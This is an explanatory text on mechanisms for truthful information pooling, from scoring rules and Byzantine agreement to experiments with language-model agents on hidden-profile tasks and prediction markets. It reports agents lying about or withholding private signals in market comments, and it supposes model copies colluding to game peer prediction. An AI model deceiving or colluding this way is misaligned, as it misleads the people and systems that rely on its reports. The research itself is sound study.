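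The prosecutor can do better with an imperfect investigation. Suppose it always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. It then incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 60%, of all defendants. Half of these are guilty, so an incriminating result raises the probability of guilt to exactly 50%, and the judge convicts. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and still convicts 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty.

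The judge gains nothing from this investigation. Acquitting everybody would be right in 70% of cases, and with the investigation the judge is still right in 70%, correctly acquitting 40% of defendants and correctly convicting 30%. Only the prosecutor benefits, because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting once the probability of guilt reaches 50%. The prosecutor loses nothing when the investigation clears defendants who would have gone free anyway, and including the guilty defendants makes the incriminating result just strong enough to convict the remaining innocent ones too.

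All of this depends on the informant's commitment. If the prosecutor could change an unfavourable result after seeing it, every result would be incriminating and the judge would ignore them all. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies informants whose commitment holds only with some probability. Suppose the office that publishes the prosecutor's result follows the announced rule with probability x and otherwise publishes whatever the prosecutor wants. If x is at least 4/7, the prosecutor can still obtain convictions in 60% of cases by designing a stricter investigation to offset the tampering. Below 4/7, tampering alone incriminates too many innocent defendants, and the judge never convicts.

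Software might make such commitments easier. A shopping assistant could publish its rule for selecting product reviews as code, and customers could check that it runs that code. They would then know that it had followed the rule, but the rule itself might still steer them.

### Payments for honest forecasts

A listener that will eventually learn the truth can pay the informant according to its accuracy, but some payment rules reward exaggeration. Suppose the informant believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. It reports a probability p, and receives p if the event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't. Its expected payment is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when it reports 100%.

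A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting its true belief. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a well-known example in 1950, which penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For a forecaster that believes q and reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only if p = q. The logarithmic rule used in the market scoring rule is also proper.

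An outside interest makes a forecaster distort its report again. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an event is q and reports p. It earns gp from the outside interest and faces a penalty of k(p − q)². It maximizes gp − k(p − q)² by reporting p = q + g/(2k). With g = 10 and k = 100, it exaggerates by five percentage points. The listener has to double k to halve the exaggeration. A listener that knows g can instead subtract the exaggeration, except near the top of the scale, where the forecaster can't report more than 100%.

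Proper scoring also requires an outcome that the forecast doesn't affect. If a forecast of failure leads a company to cancel a product, nobody learns whether it would have failed, so a wrong forecast carries no penalty. A forecaster that can influence the event may make its forecast come true. A prize for the best forecaster in a group is not proper even when each forecast receives a proper score, because an extreme forecast can raise the chance of coming first.

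### Payments when nobody learns the outcome

Many questions, such as whether a review is fair, have no observable outcome to check reports against. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed handling such cases with peer prediction, which scores one agent's report by how well it predicts another agent's report.

Suppose A and B inspect a data set that is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and each inspection is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If A finds the data sound, the probability that B does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If A finds it flawed, the probability that B finds it sound is 32%. The operator uses A's report to choose the matching forecast of B's, and pays A one minus the forecast's Brier penalty. If B is honest and A found the data sound, A expects 0.78 for saying so and 0.65 for lying, so honesty is an equilibrium.

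Honest inspection isn't the only equilibrium. If B always reports "sound" without looking, A earns 0.90 by doing the same and only 0.54 by reporting "flawed". Both agents then earn more than honest inspectors and avoid the cost of inspecting, but their reports give the operator no information.

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed comparing reports across several tasks so that agents cannot profit by always giving the same report. In a simple version, two agents each earn 1 when their reports on the same data set match and lose 1 when their reports on two different data sets match. Honest agents agree 68% of the time on the same data set and 50% of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.18 on average. Agents that always report "sound" agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and earn nothing.

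But agents can still coordinate on something irrelevant. If both report "sound" whenever the file is larger than average, and half the files are, they always agree about the same file and agree half the time about different files. They earn 0.50, far more than honest inspectors do. Two copies of a language model could do this without planning to, since they tend to react to the same superficial features of a text.

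### Reputation, penalties and bonds

An informant who deals repeatedly with the same client can lose future earnings by lying. Suppose honest advice earns the informant 10 per deal, and after each deal there is a 95% chance of another. The future deals are worth 10 × 0.95/0.05, or 190, on average. If the client leaves for good after discovering a lie, then a lie that is sure to be discovered is profitable only if it brings in more than 190. If the client discovers only half of all lies, the threshold falls to 95.

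An agent may therefore behave well in many small deals and cheat in a large one. Reputation is also weak near the end of a relationship, or when an agent can drop a bad name and start again under a new one. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when new names are easy to get, honest newcomers suffer too, because others have to treat every newcomer with suspicion.

In 2001, Stephen Morris showed that concern for reputation can make an adviser lie even when it shares the listener's interests. The adviser might be mistaken for a biased one, so if the true advice is what a biased adviser would give, it may withhold that advice to protect its influence over later decisions.

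A penalty works faster than a reputation. If checks catch one lie in ten, the penalty for a lie that gains 50 has to exceed 500 to deter it. An agent that owns nothing can't pay that, so the listener may demand a bond, a deposit that the agent forfeits if a check finds a lie. Small honest agents may be unable to afford one. If checks also wrongly condemn 1% of honest reports, an honest agent with a bond of 500 loses an average of 5 per report. Somebody also has to judge disputes, and may have interests of their own.

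*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) considers an adviser that can send both messages that carry a penalty if falsified and messages that don't. As the penalty shrinks, the result approaches that of pure cheap talk, so token penalties achieve very little. Large penalties change the form of deception. Mahmud and colleagues note that punishing statements found to be false makes omissions and uncheckable exaggerations more attractive.

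### Members that may send anything

Payments and penalties work only if the informant responds to them. Engineers of critical systems often don't assume this, and plan for Byzantine agents. These are members of a group that may send any message, through fault or malice, without the others knowing which members they are. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved the basic limit in 1980, and in 1982 they described the problem with a story about generals of the Byzantine army, some of them traitors.

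Suppose a coordinator tells several workers either to switch to a backup database or to stay on the current one. All honest workers must make the same choice, or their records will diverge. If the coordinator is honest, they must also follow its order. When members can't sign their messages, a method can guarantee both only if fewer than a third of the group, including the coordinator, are traitors. A group of four can therefore tolerate one traitor, and a group of seven can tolerate two.

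With a coordinator, two workers and one traitor, three situations look alike to somebody:

| Traitor | Coordinator tells worker 1 | Coordinator tells worker 2 | What the traitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 2 | Switch | Switch | Tells worker 1 that its order was "stay" |
| Worker 1 | Stay | Stay | Tells worker 2 that its order was "switch" |
| Coordinator | Switch | Stay | Gives the workers different orders |

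When worker 2 is the traitor, worker 1 hears "switch" from the coordinator and "stay" from worker 2. It must switch, because the coordinator is honest. When the coordinator is the traitor, worker 1 hears the same things, so it switches again. Worker 2, told to stay, does so because it can't rule out that worker 1 is the traitor, so the two honest workers make different choices. Further rounds of messages don't help, since the traitor can keep behaving as an honest member would have in the other situation.

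A fourth member solves the problem. Each of the three workers tells the other two which order it received from the coordinator, then follows the majority of the one order it received and the two it was told about. If one worker is the traitor, every honest worker has two correct orders out of three. If the coordinator is the traitor, all the workers are honest, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same majority.

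The result for three members extends to larger groups. If a method let nine members tolerate three traitors, three computers could run it by each simulating three members. One faulty computer would then act as three traitors, so the method would let three computers tolerate one faulty computer, which the result for three members shows is impossible.

Digital signatures remove the limit if messages arrive within a known time. A worker can't misreport an order that the coordinator has signed, and a coordinator that signs two different orders exposes itself. But Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1988 that if messages may take an unknown time to arrive, the group again needs more than three times as many members as traitors, even with signatures. It needs the extra members because it can't tell slow members from silent traitors.

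These guarantees concern agreement, and a group can agree on something false. If an honest coordinator wrongly believes that the current database has failed, the method ensures that every honest worker follows its mistaken order. Similarly, a signature proves who sent a claim but not that the claim is true.

### Networks with few links

The four-member method needs a link between every pair of members. In a large, sparse network, an agent hears from only a few neighbours, and the number of bad ones among them is what matters. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts a local condition from earlier work on control systems. The condition is that every agent outside the bad set has at most F bad neighbours.

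The network must also be well connected, in a sense called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. Suppose two teams of ten are fully linked internally, and each agent has one link to the other team. Every agent has ten neighbours but only one outside its team, so the network isn't 2-robust. If each agent discards one neighbour's report as suspicious, the teams may lose contact and settle on different answers.

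Heath LeBlanc and co-authors proved the standard result for numerical estimates in 2013. In each round, an agent ignores up to F of its neighbours' values above its own and up to F below, starting with the most extreme, and averages the rest. If each honest agent has at most F dishonest neighbours and the network is (2F + 1)-robust, the honest agents converge on a single value within the range of their initial estimates. When F is 1, a 3-robust network is enough.

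Text answers have no highest or lowest value, so Lee and colleagues have each agent score its neighbours' answers and drop up to F that it rates below its own. Since each agent drops at most F answers, an (F + 1)-robust network is enough to leave every agent some input and keep the network from splitting. The remaining answers score at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent, but they may still be wrong, because a persuasive wrong answer can earn a high score.

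Lee and colleagues also count an agent as Byzantine if it makes a mistake, since its neighbours can't distinguish error from malice. If a question misleads most models, the number of Byzantine agents can therefore exceed the limit of F even without an attacker.

### False identities

All these limits are stated in terms of the number of members, so they depend on knowing that each member is a separate agent. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, examines what happens when one participant joins a group under many names. This is called a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities.

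Suppose seven honest agents use a method that is guaranteed to work as long as traitors make up less than a third of the group. An attacker with three accounts can't break the guarantee, because three is less than a third of ten. A fourth account makes four traitors among eleven, which is too many. With eight accounts, the attacker wins any majority vote.

Douceur argued that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a large network can't, under realistic conditions, prevent one attacker from posing as many members. An agent sees only the messages that others send, so it can at best set each name a task that uses up computing power, storage or bandwidth. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. If the tasks aren't all done at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same resources and pass as any number.

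False identities undermine several of the earlier remedies too. Under peer prediction, an attacker's accounts can confirm each other's reports and collect the rewards. An operator that pays each forecaster by score may pay ten times for one forecast submitted from ten accounts. A market scoring rule avoids that problem, since its total payment doesn't depend on how many accounts trade. Weighting votes by deposits or computing power also removes the advantage of extra accounts, but it gives control to whoever can afford the most.

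A registry that ties every agent to a verified owner would stop one company from posing as a thousand, but a thousand owners could still run the same model. Their agents would be honest and separately registered, yet a rule that gives each agent one vote would count each shared mistake a thousand times.

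## Experiments on language models that pool facts by talking

A group can fail to combine its evidence even when every member is honest and wants the same result. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that people in a discussion tend to repeat facts that everyone already has and leave out facts that only one of them knows. They used a hidden profile, a group task in which the shared facts point to a wrong answer and the facts that only one member has point to the right one. Researchers now give similar tasks to language models.

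### The evacuation task

In one task from HiddenBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, four agents lead a village that must evacuate after heavy rain. They can go to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know the same seven facts, and each also knows one fact that the others don't.

| Destination | What all four agents know | What only one agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge over the river leads there; its hotels have supplies | A: the river is just below the bridge. B: a dam upstream is about to release water |
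| East Town | A tunnel leads there; it offers shelter and volunteers | C: a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. D: a massive fire is blocking the truck |
| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there; its school is usable but lacks privacy; a mudslide blocks the trails | Nothing |

The river is about to flood the bridge, and the fire has cut off the tunnel. That leaves the driveway to North Hill, which looks like the worst choice to anyone who knows only the shared facts.

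A knows that the river is high but not that it will rise, and B knows about the dam but not how close the water is to the bridge. As in the coin question, the two facts are useful mainly together, so neither agent has much reason to think its own fact is important.

The agents take turns writing messages of one or two sentences, and then each votes. Their instructions do not mention that the others have different facts. Li and colleagues compare these votes with those of agents that had all eleven facts from the start.

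They also gave three tasks of this kind, including the evacuation, to 96 people in groups of four. The groups chatted for 15 minutes. Each person earned $1 for a right answer and another $1 if the whole group chose correctly. The table shows how often individual votes were right in these groups and in groups of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
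|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the accuracy of people's first votes and the accuracy they reached with all the facts, but only 31% of the same gap for GPT-4.1. The model was better than people at drawing a conclusion from a complete list of facts but worse at putting the list together.

### Fifteen models on 65 tasks

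The full benchmark has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from earlier experiments with people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own. This selection guarantees low scores before discussion, but not after it.

Most of them did fail. The earlier figures of 30.1% for groups and 80.7% for single agents with all the facts are averages over 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with its groups rising from 21.7% before discussion to 67.1% afterwards, but a single agent with all the facts reached 98.1%. Groups of GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from talking. A model's ability to reason well on its own did not reliably carry over to groups, since groups of the GPT-5 versions did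 little better than groups of the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

The newest of these models date from 2025, but the problem persists in at least some later ones. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, ran HiddenBench on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model. Groups of its agents were right 43.1% of the time when they simply took turns to speak, and 95.4% of the time when every agent had all the facts.

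### Why the facts stay private

A group could fail because its agents do not share their facts or because they cannot use what they hear. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues made every agent post everything it knew in its first message. On a set of 18 tasks, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17.3% to 98.2%. The models could evidently use the facts once they had them. An extra agent that summarised the discussion after each round could include only facts that someone had mentioned, and it helped less, bringing GPT-4.1 to 24.1% and Flash to 71.3%.

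The size of these gains depends on the choice of tasks. Flash groups started at 17.3% accuracy on these 18 tasks, well below their 55.0% on the full benchmark.

Li and colleagues concluded that agents do not consider what the others might know but have not mentioned. In the weaker groups, agents agreed on an option before they had shared their private facts. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to say that a fact was new to them and to ask for more.

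Explaining the situation to the agents solved only part of the problem. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their facts differed raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Messages were limited to one or two sentences, which may have held the agents back, because an agent with eight facts could not list them all at once. However, 15 rounds gave each agent plenty of chances to mention one private fact.

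Longer discussions did not reliably help either. GPT-4.1 groups were right 10.8% of the time after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. The drop between 15 and 20 rounds could be due to chance, because there were only three tasks.

Accuracy after discussion fell as groups grew, from 51.4% with three agents to 2.3% with seven. Some decline is expected because the generated tasks require every member's fact. If each agent independently mentions its fact with probability 80%, a group of three will mention all its facts 51% of the time, but a group of seven will do so only 21% of the time. The measured accuracy with seven agents was much lower than 21%, though it comes from only five tasks.

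*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) found the same failure on different tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Five agents saw four shared criteria that favoured a wrong option, and each also saw two private criteria that favoured the right one. After a debate they were right 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens. All five agents mentioned both of their private criteria in only 6% of cases.

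A smaller test in the same paper used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B. Groups of agents running this model never reached the right answer, although a single copy given all the evidence always did. The agents put 94% of their text into reasoning that the others could not see.

### Changing the rules of the discussion

Li and colleagues then tried a simple protocol. For two rounds, each agent states one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before it votes. The instructions still do not reveal that the agents have different facts.

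On the 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% for the smaller Flash-Lite. It probably works because the shared facts favour the leading option, so an agent that has to argue against that option will often find its best argument in its private fact.

Telling one agent in four to disagree was less dependable. On three tasks, it raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

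Consilience, the system that Babu and colleagues published in August 2026, adapts its requests to the conversation. After each message, every agent reports how likely it considers each option. A controller uses these reports and the transcript to choose the next request, which can be for a challenge to the leading answer, an explanation of a disagreement, or new facts. Requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least, and the other requests go to the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's.

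Across 12 models, groups with a controller that followed fixed rules were right 83% of the time on average, compared with 26% for groups that simply took turns. The fixed rules also did slightly better than a small trained network or a language model acting as controller. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 100%. The gain was smaller on a second set of tasks, about travel planning, where the best controller averaged 66.8%, compared with 49.8% for taking turns.

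Consilience explicitly prompts its agents for facts that nobody has shared, a hint that the simpler protocol does not include. It also uses a computationally intensive statistical check, which tries every possible request before choosing one. The check's guarantee applies to a score for the state of the discussion, not to the final answer. The check made little difference to accuracy, since the same rules without it averaged 82% on the same 12 models.

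Groups using Consilience even beat the 70% average of agents that had all the facts. Some of this advantage may come from extra computation, because the groups could work through the evidence over many messages, while the agents with all the facts answered without discussion.

HiddenBench also does not show how much harm these methods could do in ordinary use. The shared facts are misleading in all of its tasks, so arguing against the leading option is always a good idea. In practice the leading option is often right, and an agent told to argue against it might talk the group out of a correct answer.

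Both methods also rely on honest replies. No agent in these experiments gains by lying, so agents asked for a new fact give a true one. An agent that owned the hotels in West City could answer the same request with a made-up one. The researchers also know the right answer to each task, whereas a group at work usually learns it only later, if at all.

### One agent or several on the same budget

The case for using a group is much weaker if one agent can see all the evidence. In April 2026 Tran and Kiela compared single agents with five kinds of group on questions that require several linked facts. Every group started with the full question, so it had no scattered evidence to pool. The agents in a group also had to split a budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning towards an answer, that was the same size as the single agent's.

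The table gives average accuracy over two sets of questions and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the chain, each agent handles one step and passes its result to the next. In the debate, two agents answer separately and then criticise each other.

| Thinking tokens | One agent | Chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
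| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, no system had room to reason usefully. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the best average of any design, although debate almost matched it at 10,000. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro with 5,000 tokens, where debate answered 47.0% of the harder set of questions correctly and the single agent 41.9%.

Tran and Kiela also compared the reasoning of single agents and chains running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The chains considered about twice as many people, places and other named things. This wider search led them to the right answer on 72 questions that the single agent missed. On 124 questions, the single agent was right and the chain was wrong, often because the chain had drifted from the question.

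Earlier studies often compared a group with one answer from one model. But five agents make five attempts, so part of any improvement may come from the extra attempts and not from the conversation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies with this in mind, including Tran and Kiela's. In five of them, groups could be compared with both a single answer and several independent answers, usually combined by a vote. Groups beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did no better than the single model when it could also make several attempts.

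One of the nine, a 2025 study by Choi, Zhu and Li, shows how much repetition can improve accuracy. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%, but a vote among five answers given before any debate reached 74.7%. Across the eight studies with repeated attempts or equal budgets, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than the single model. Most of the nine were sceptical audits, so this average may not be typical of research on such groups.

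The theoretical case for a single agent assumes that it uses its material perfectly. Tran and Kiela tested what happens when it cannot by replacing some of the material's tokens with random ones. A single agent still did better than a chain when 30% of the tokens were replaced, but the chain was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it.

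In July 2026 Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, replied that the equal-budget result describes only one side of a trade-off. A single agent accumulates a long history of its own reasoning and actions, which can confuse a weaker model. Agents in a chain pass on a short summary instead, which removes clutter but may also remove something the next agent needs. If M is the full history and m the summary, their measure of the benefit of passing on m is

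H(M | m) − βΔ.

The first term is the amount of information in the history that the summary leaves out. Δ is the part of the lost information that matters for the next agent's task, and β is a weight that is larger for more capable models. Yu and colleagues infer β from a model's general ability rather than measuring it, so the formula can suggest the direction of a difference but not its size.

In one experiment, a chain of agents and a single agent worked through the same sequence of subtasks. The single agent kept the full history, while the agents in the chain saw only summaries of earlier work. The table shows how many percentage points better or worse the chain did than the single agent.

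| Task | What the next agent needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | The location of an object | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Online shopping | Product details and search history | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Office work | Exact records, such as IDs and times | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Trips with strict requirements | Consistency across the whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

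Chains did best when a short summary could include everything the next agent needed. Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model, gained little from shorter histories, and its performance fell sharply on trip planning, where summaries dropped details it could have used.

The single agent in this comparison was at a disadvantage because it had to follow the chain's division of the work. When a single Qwen3.5-27B agent could do the household chores in its own way, it succeeded 90.3% of the time, slightly more often than the chain (89.5%). Qwen2.5-7B still did much better in a chain (54.5%) than alone (36.6%). All the systems had the same limit on steps but not on tokens, so these results do not overturn the equal-budget findings, though they support the narrower claim that dividing the work can help a model that handles a long history poorly.

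When Yu and colleagues removed the object's location and condition from the summaries for household chores, success fell by only 1.5 points for the two weaker models and 5.2 points for the strongest. Much of the summaries' benefit for weaker models therefore seems to come from having less to read.

### The model that writes the summary

How much information a summary preserves depends heavily on the model that writes it. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025), He, Narayan and colleagues had small models summarise long documents for another model, which then answered a question from the summary alone. The small models were also given the question, so they could select the information relevant to it.

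Replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 summariser with a 7-billion-parameter one made answers about a set of synthetic patient records 1.6 times as accurate. Enlarging the reader from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters improved accuracy by only 12%.

The larger summariser also wrote summaries that were less than a quarter as long, so producing one took only 1.3% more computation, even though the model was almost five times the size.

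He and colleagues also estimated how much information each summary carried about its source. They compared the probability that a model would write the summary after reading its source document with the average probability across a set of documents. A summary scores close to zero if it would fit any patient and high if it fits only one. By this measure, the 7-billion-parameter model conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token as the smaller one. The estimate cannot exceed the information needed to identify one document in the set, which is about 4.3 bits for 20 documents. Details that distinguish a patient also raise the score even if they have no bearing on the answer.

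With summarisers of 7 to 8 billion parameters, answers about the patient records were up to four percentage points more accurate than when OpenAI's GPT-4o read the records itself. With summarisers of the same size, answers about company filings were 97% as accurate as GPT-4o's. A system that wrote research reports used summarisers of only 3 billion parameters and reached 99% of a leading model's accuracy at 26% of the cost.

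Among summaries with errors, 36.3% gave a wrong answer, 33.3% gave no answer, and 30.4% left out necessary details. A reader that finds no answer can request another summary or go back to the document. It gets no such warning when the answer is wrong, because it has nothing to compare the summary with.

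## Experiments on language models trading in a prediction market

The agents in the discussion experiments all wanted the same result and could describe their evidence. Traders compete, and they learn about each other mainly from their trades. In theory, that should be enough to pool their information if the contract is separable, however hard the reasoning is. Galanis tested this prediction on language models in January 2026, and again with stronger models in April.

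### Three traders and four kinds of market

In every market, three agents bet on whether a company's profits will exceed 1 million. The answer depends on sales in countries A, B and C, each equally likely to be strong or weak, independently of the others. The agents start with £1,000 each and trade in a fixed order with an automatic market maker that uses the logarithmic scoring rule with b = 100, as in the earlier examples. A contract pays £1 if the answer is Yes. All three agents know how sales determine the answer and which countries each agent has information about. Together they always have enough evidence to settle the question.

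| Market | Yes if sales are strong in | Each trader knows about | Actual sales | Ideal price after each trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two countries | One country | All strong (Yes) | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | All three | One country | Only C weak (No) | 0.25, 0.5, 0 |
| Hard | All three | One country | All strong (Yes) | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Very Hard | Exactly two | Two countries | All strong (No) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

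The ideal prices are the ones agents would set if each interpreted the earlier trades correctly and considered only its profit from the current trade. One trade per agent is then enough to reach the truth.

Markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, with one trade per round, and the price started at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. In half of the configurations, agents could post public comments. Galanis told agents to maximise their profit either in the current round or over all rounds. Combined with the four kinds of market, these choices give 144 configurations. Twelve teams, built from eight models, traded in every configuration. Eight teams consisted of three copies of one model, and the other four mixed different models. A coding error added 44 markets, which brought the first wave to 1,772.

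### How much each trader has to infer

In the Easy market, trader 1 knows that sales in A are strong. The answer is then Yes unless B and C are both weak, so trader 1 should set the price at 0.75. If A had been weak, trader 1 would have set the price at 0.25. Trader 2 can therefore tell from the price that A is strong, and since it also knows that B is strong, it moves the price to 1. Trader 2's inference takes one step of reasoning about another agent.

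Trader 3 needs two such steps in the Hard market, but it can take them separately. If sales in A were weak, trader 1 would have set the price at 0, and if sales in B were weak, trader 2 would have done the same. The price isn't 0, so sales must be strong in both countries.

The Very Hard market is a version of the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which people can see everyone's face except their own. Trader 1 knows about countries B and C, trader 2 about A and C, and trader 3 about A and B. Each sees two strong countries and has to work out whether the third is weak, which would make the answer Yes.

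1. Trader 1 sets the price at 0.5. If B and C had both been weak, Yes would have been impossible and the price would be 0. Everyone now knows that at least one of the two is strong.
2. Trader 2 leaves the price at 0.5. If C had been weak, trader 2 would have known from the first trade that B was strong. With A also strong, that would have made exactly two, and trader 2 would have moved the price to 1.
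3. Trader 3 concludes that C is strong. All three countries are strong, so the answer is No and the price should fall to 0.

Trader 3 has to work out what trader 2 would have inferred from trader 1's price if C had been weak. Its only clue is that trader 2 did not move the price.

People find this hard too. Galanis cites several experiments in which most people managed no more than two steps of reasoning about others. In one of them, a 2015 study by Terri Kneeland, 93% of people chose rationally, but only 44% also relied on others to be rational and to expect everyone else to be rational, as trader 3 must do here. The language models could describe the dirty faces puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it in a separate session, but none seems to have recognised it while trading.

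### How accurate the prices were

The April wave had 576 markets, with three copies of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, or one of each.

| Market | Median probability given to the correct outcome, January | Final price within 0.1 of the truth, January | Final price within 0.1 of the truth, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Almost 1 | 68.5% | 80.6% |
| Medium | Almost 1 | 69.3% | 100% |
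| Hard | 0.73 | 44.0% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | 0.5 | 18.7% | 16.7% |

Many markets failed in ways the medians don't show, and some of these failures had nothing to do with reading other agents' trades. Trader 3 makes the last trade in every market, and in the Medium market its initial information establishes that the answer is No. Even so, 15.2% of the January Medium markets ended with a price above 0.9 for Yes, compared with none of the April ones.

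Galanis published part of one Easy market in which the agents traded badly and still reached the right price. Trader 1 correctly put the probability of Yes at 0.75. It then bought 534 contracts, which pushed the price to about 0.995, and wrote that this was "still below my true belief". Based on its estimate of 0.75, this purchase had an expected loss of £65, while buying 110 contracts would have brought the price to 0.75 with an expected profit of £13. Trader 2 then paid £499.52 for 500 more contracts, so it stood to gain 48 pence or lose the whole sum. Trader 3 also bought 500.

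Such overtrading can look like skill. Every market of a given kind used the same sales figures, so the answer was always Yes in the Hard market and always No in the Very Hard one. The weaker models' prices drifted towards 0.75 in both, so a general tendency to buy Yes may partly explain their apparent success in the Hard market.

In the Very Hard market, the main difference between weaker and stronger models was in how they failed.

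| Final price in the Very Hard market | January, all teams | January, four most capable teams | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the truth | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Within 0.1 of 0.5 | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| More than 0.9 from the truth | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Anything else | 13.4% | 12.5% | 6.9% |

Each trader would set a price of 0.5 from its own evidence alone, so these markets added nothing to what each agent already knew. Galanis attributes this to a limit on how many steps of reasoning the models can manage. But 0.5 may also be a sensible price for an agent that doubts its partners. If trader 2 did not understand the first trade, then leaving the price unchanged reveals nothing about C, and trader 3 has no reason to change it either. The theorem rules out such doubts by assuming that all traders are rational and know this about each other. Pairing a language model with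 two programs that always set the ideal price, and telling the model that they do, would distinguish between the two explanations.

Stronger models still made confident errors in the Hard market, where 18.8% of the April markets ended more than 0.9 from the truth, compared with 16.0% for the four most capable January teams.

### What else affected the price

In Galanis's experiment, public comments, longer markets and instructions to plan ahead made no detectable difference to accuracy. The experiment was large enough to detect an average effect of comments as small as about 7% of the standard deviation of the error. It was less sensitive to the effect of the planning instructions and could have missed a benefit in the Hard market.

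In theory, comments should have no effect, because trading alone should pool the evidence. This can explain the result only in markets where the price was right. In the Very Hard market, one honest comment from trader 1 or trader 2 would have given trader 3 the answer, if trader 3 had believed it.

Galanis then ran 1,728 more markets in which agents first read a summary of the earlier findings, and accuracy did not improve. The summary included general results, such as that trading third was most profitable, but no worked examples of how to interpret a price, so this is a narrow test of whether agents can learn from experience.

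The starting price had no average effect either. Galanis at first reported that it did not matter at all, but the later analysis found that in the Very Hard market, starting closer to the truth made the worst errors larger. This may be because the truth there is 0 but the ideal first price is 0.5. If the price starts at 0.3, trader 1 has to buy, and the others may mistake the rise for good news.

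Galanis compared the models using an index of general ability, on which they scored between 7 and 46. Teams with higher scores had smaller errors on average, mainly because they avoided extreme mistakes. Their median market was no more accurate than that of lower-scoring teams. An agent's profit rose with its own score and fell as its team's average rose.

Most agents lost money. The average loss was about £46 per agent per market, whereas ideal trading would have earned them £25. The three traders together paid the market maker about £138 per market, instead of earning a subsidy from it, because they often pushed the price the wrong way.

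### What the agents told each other

With each trade, an agent wrote a private note that only it would see in later rounds. In markets with comments, it could also post a public message. Private notes averaged 83.5 words and public messages 40. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each public message revealed the agent's private signal, withheld it or stated the opposite. Agents withheld their signal or lied about it more often in the three harder markets than in the Easy one. They also did so more often after reading the summary of earlier findings, including that comments had no effect on accuracy.

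Their candour varied from round to round. The table shows the odds that an agent withheld or lied, relative to round 1.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
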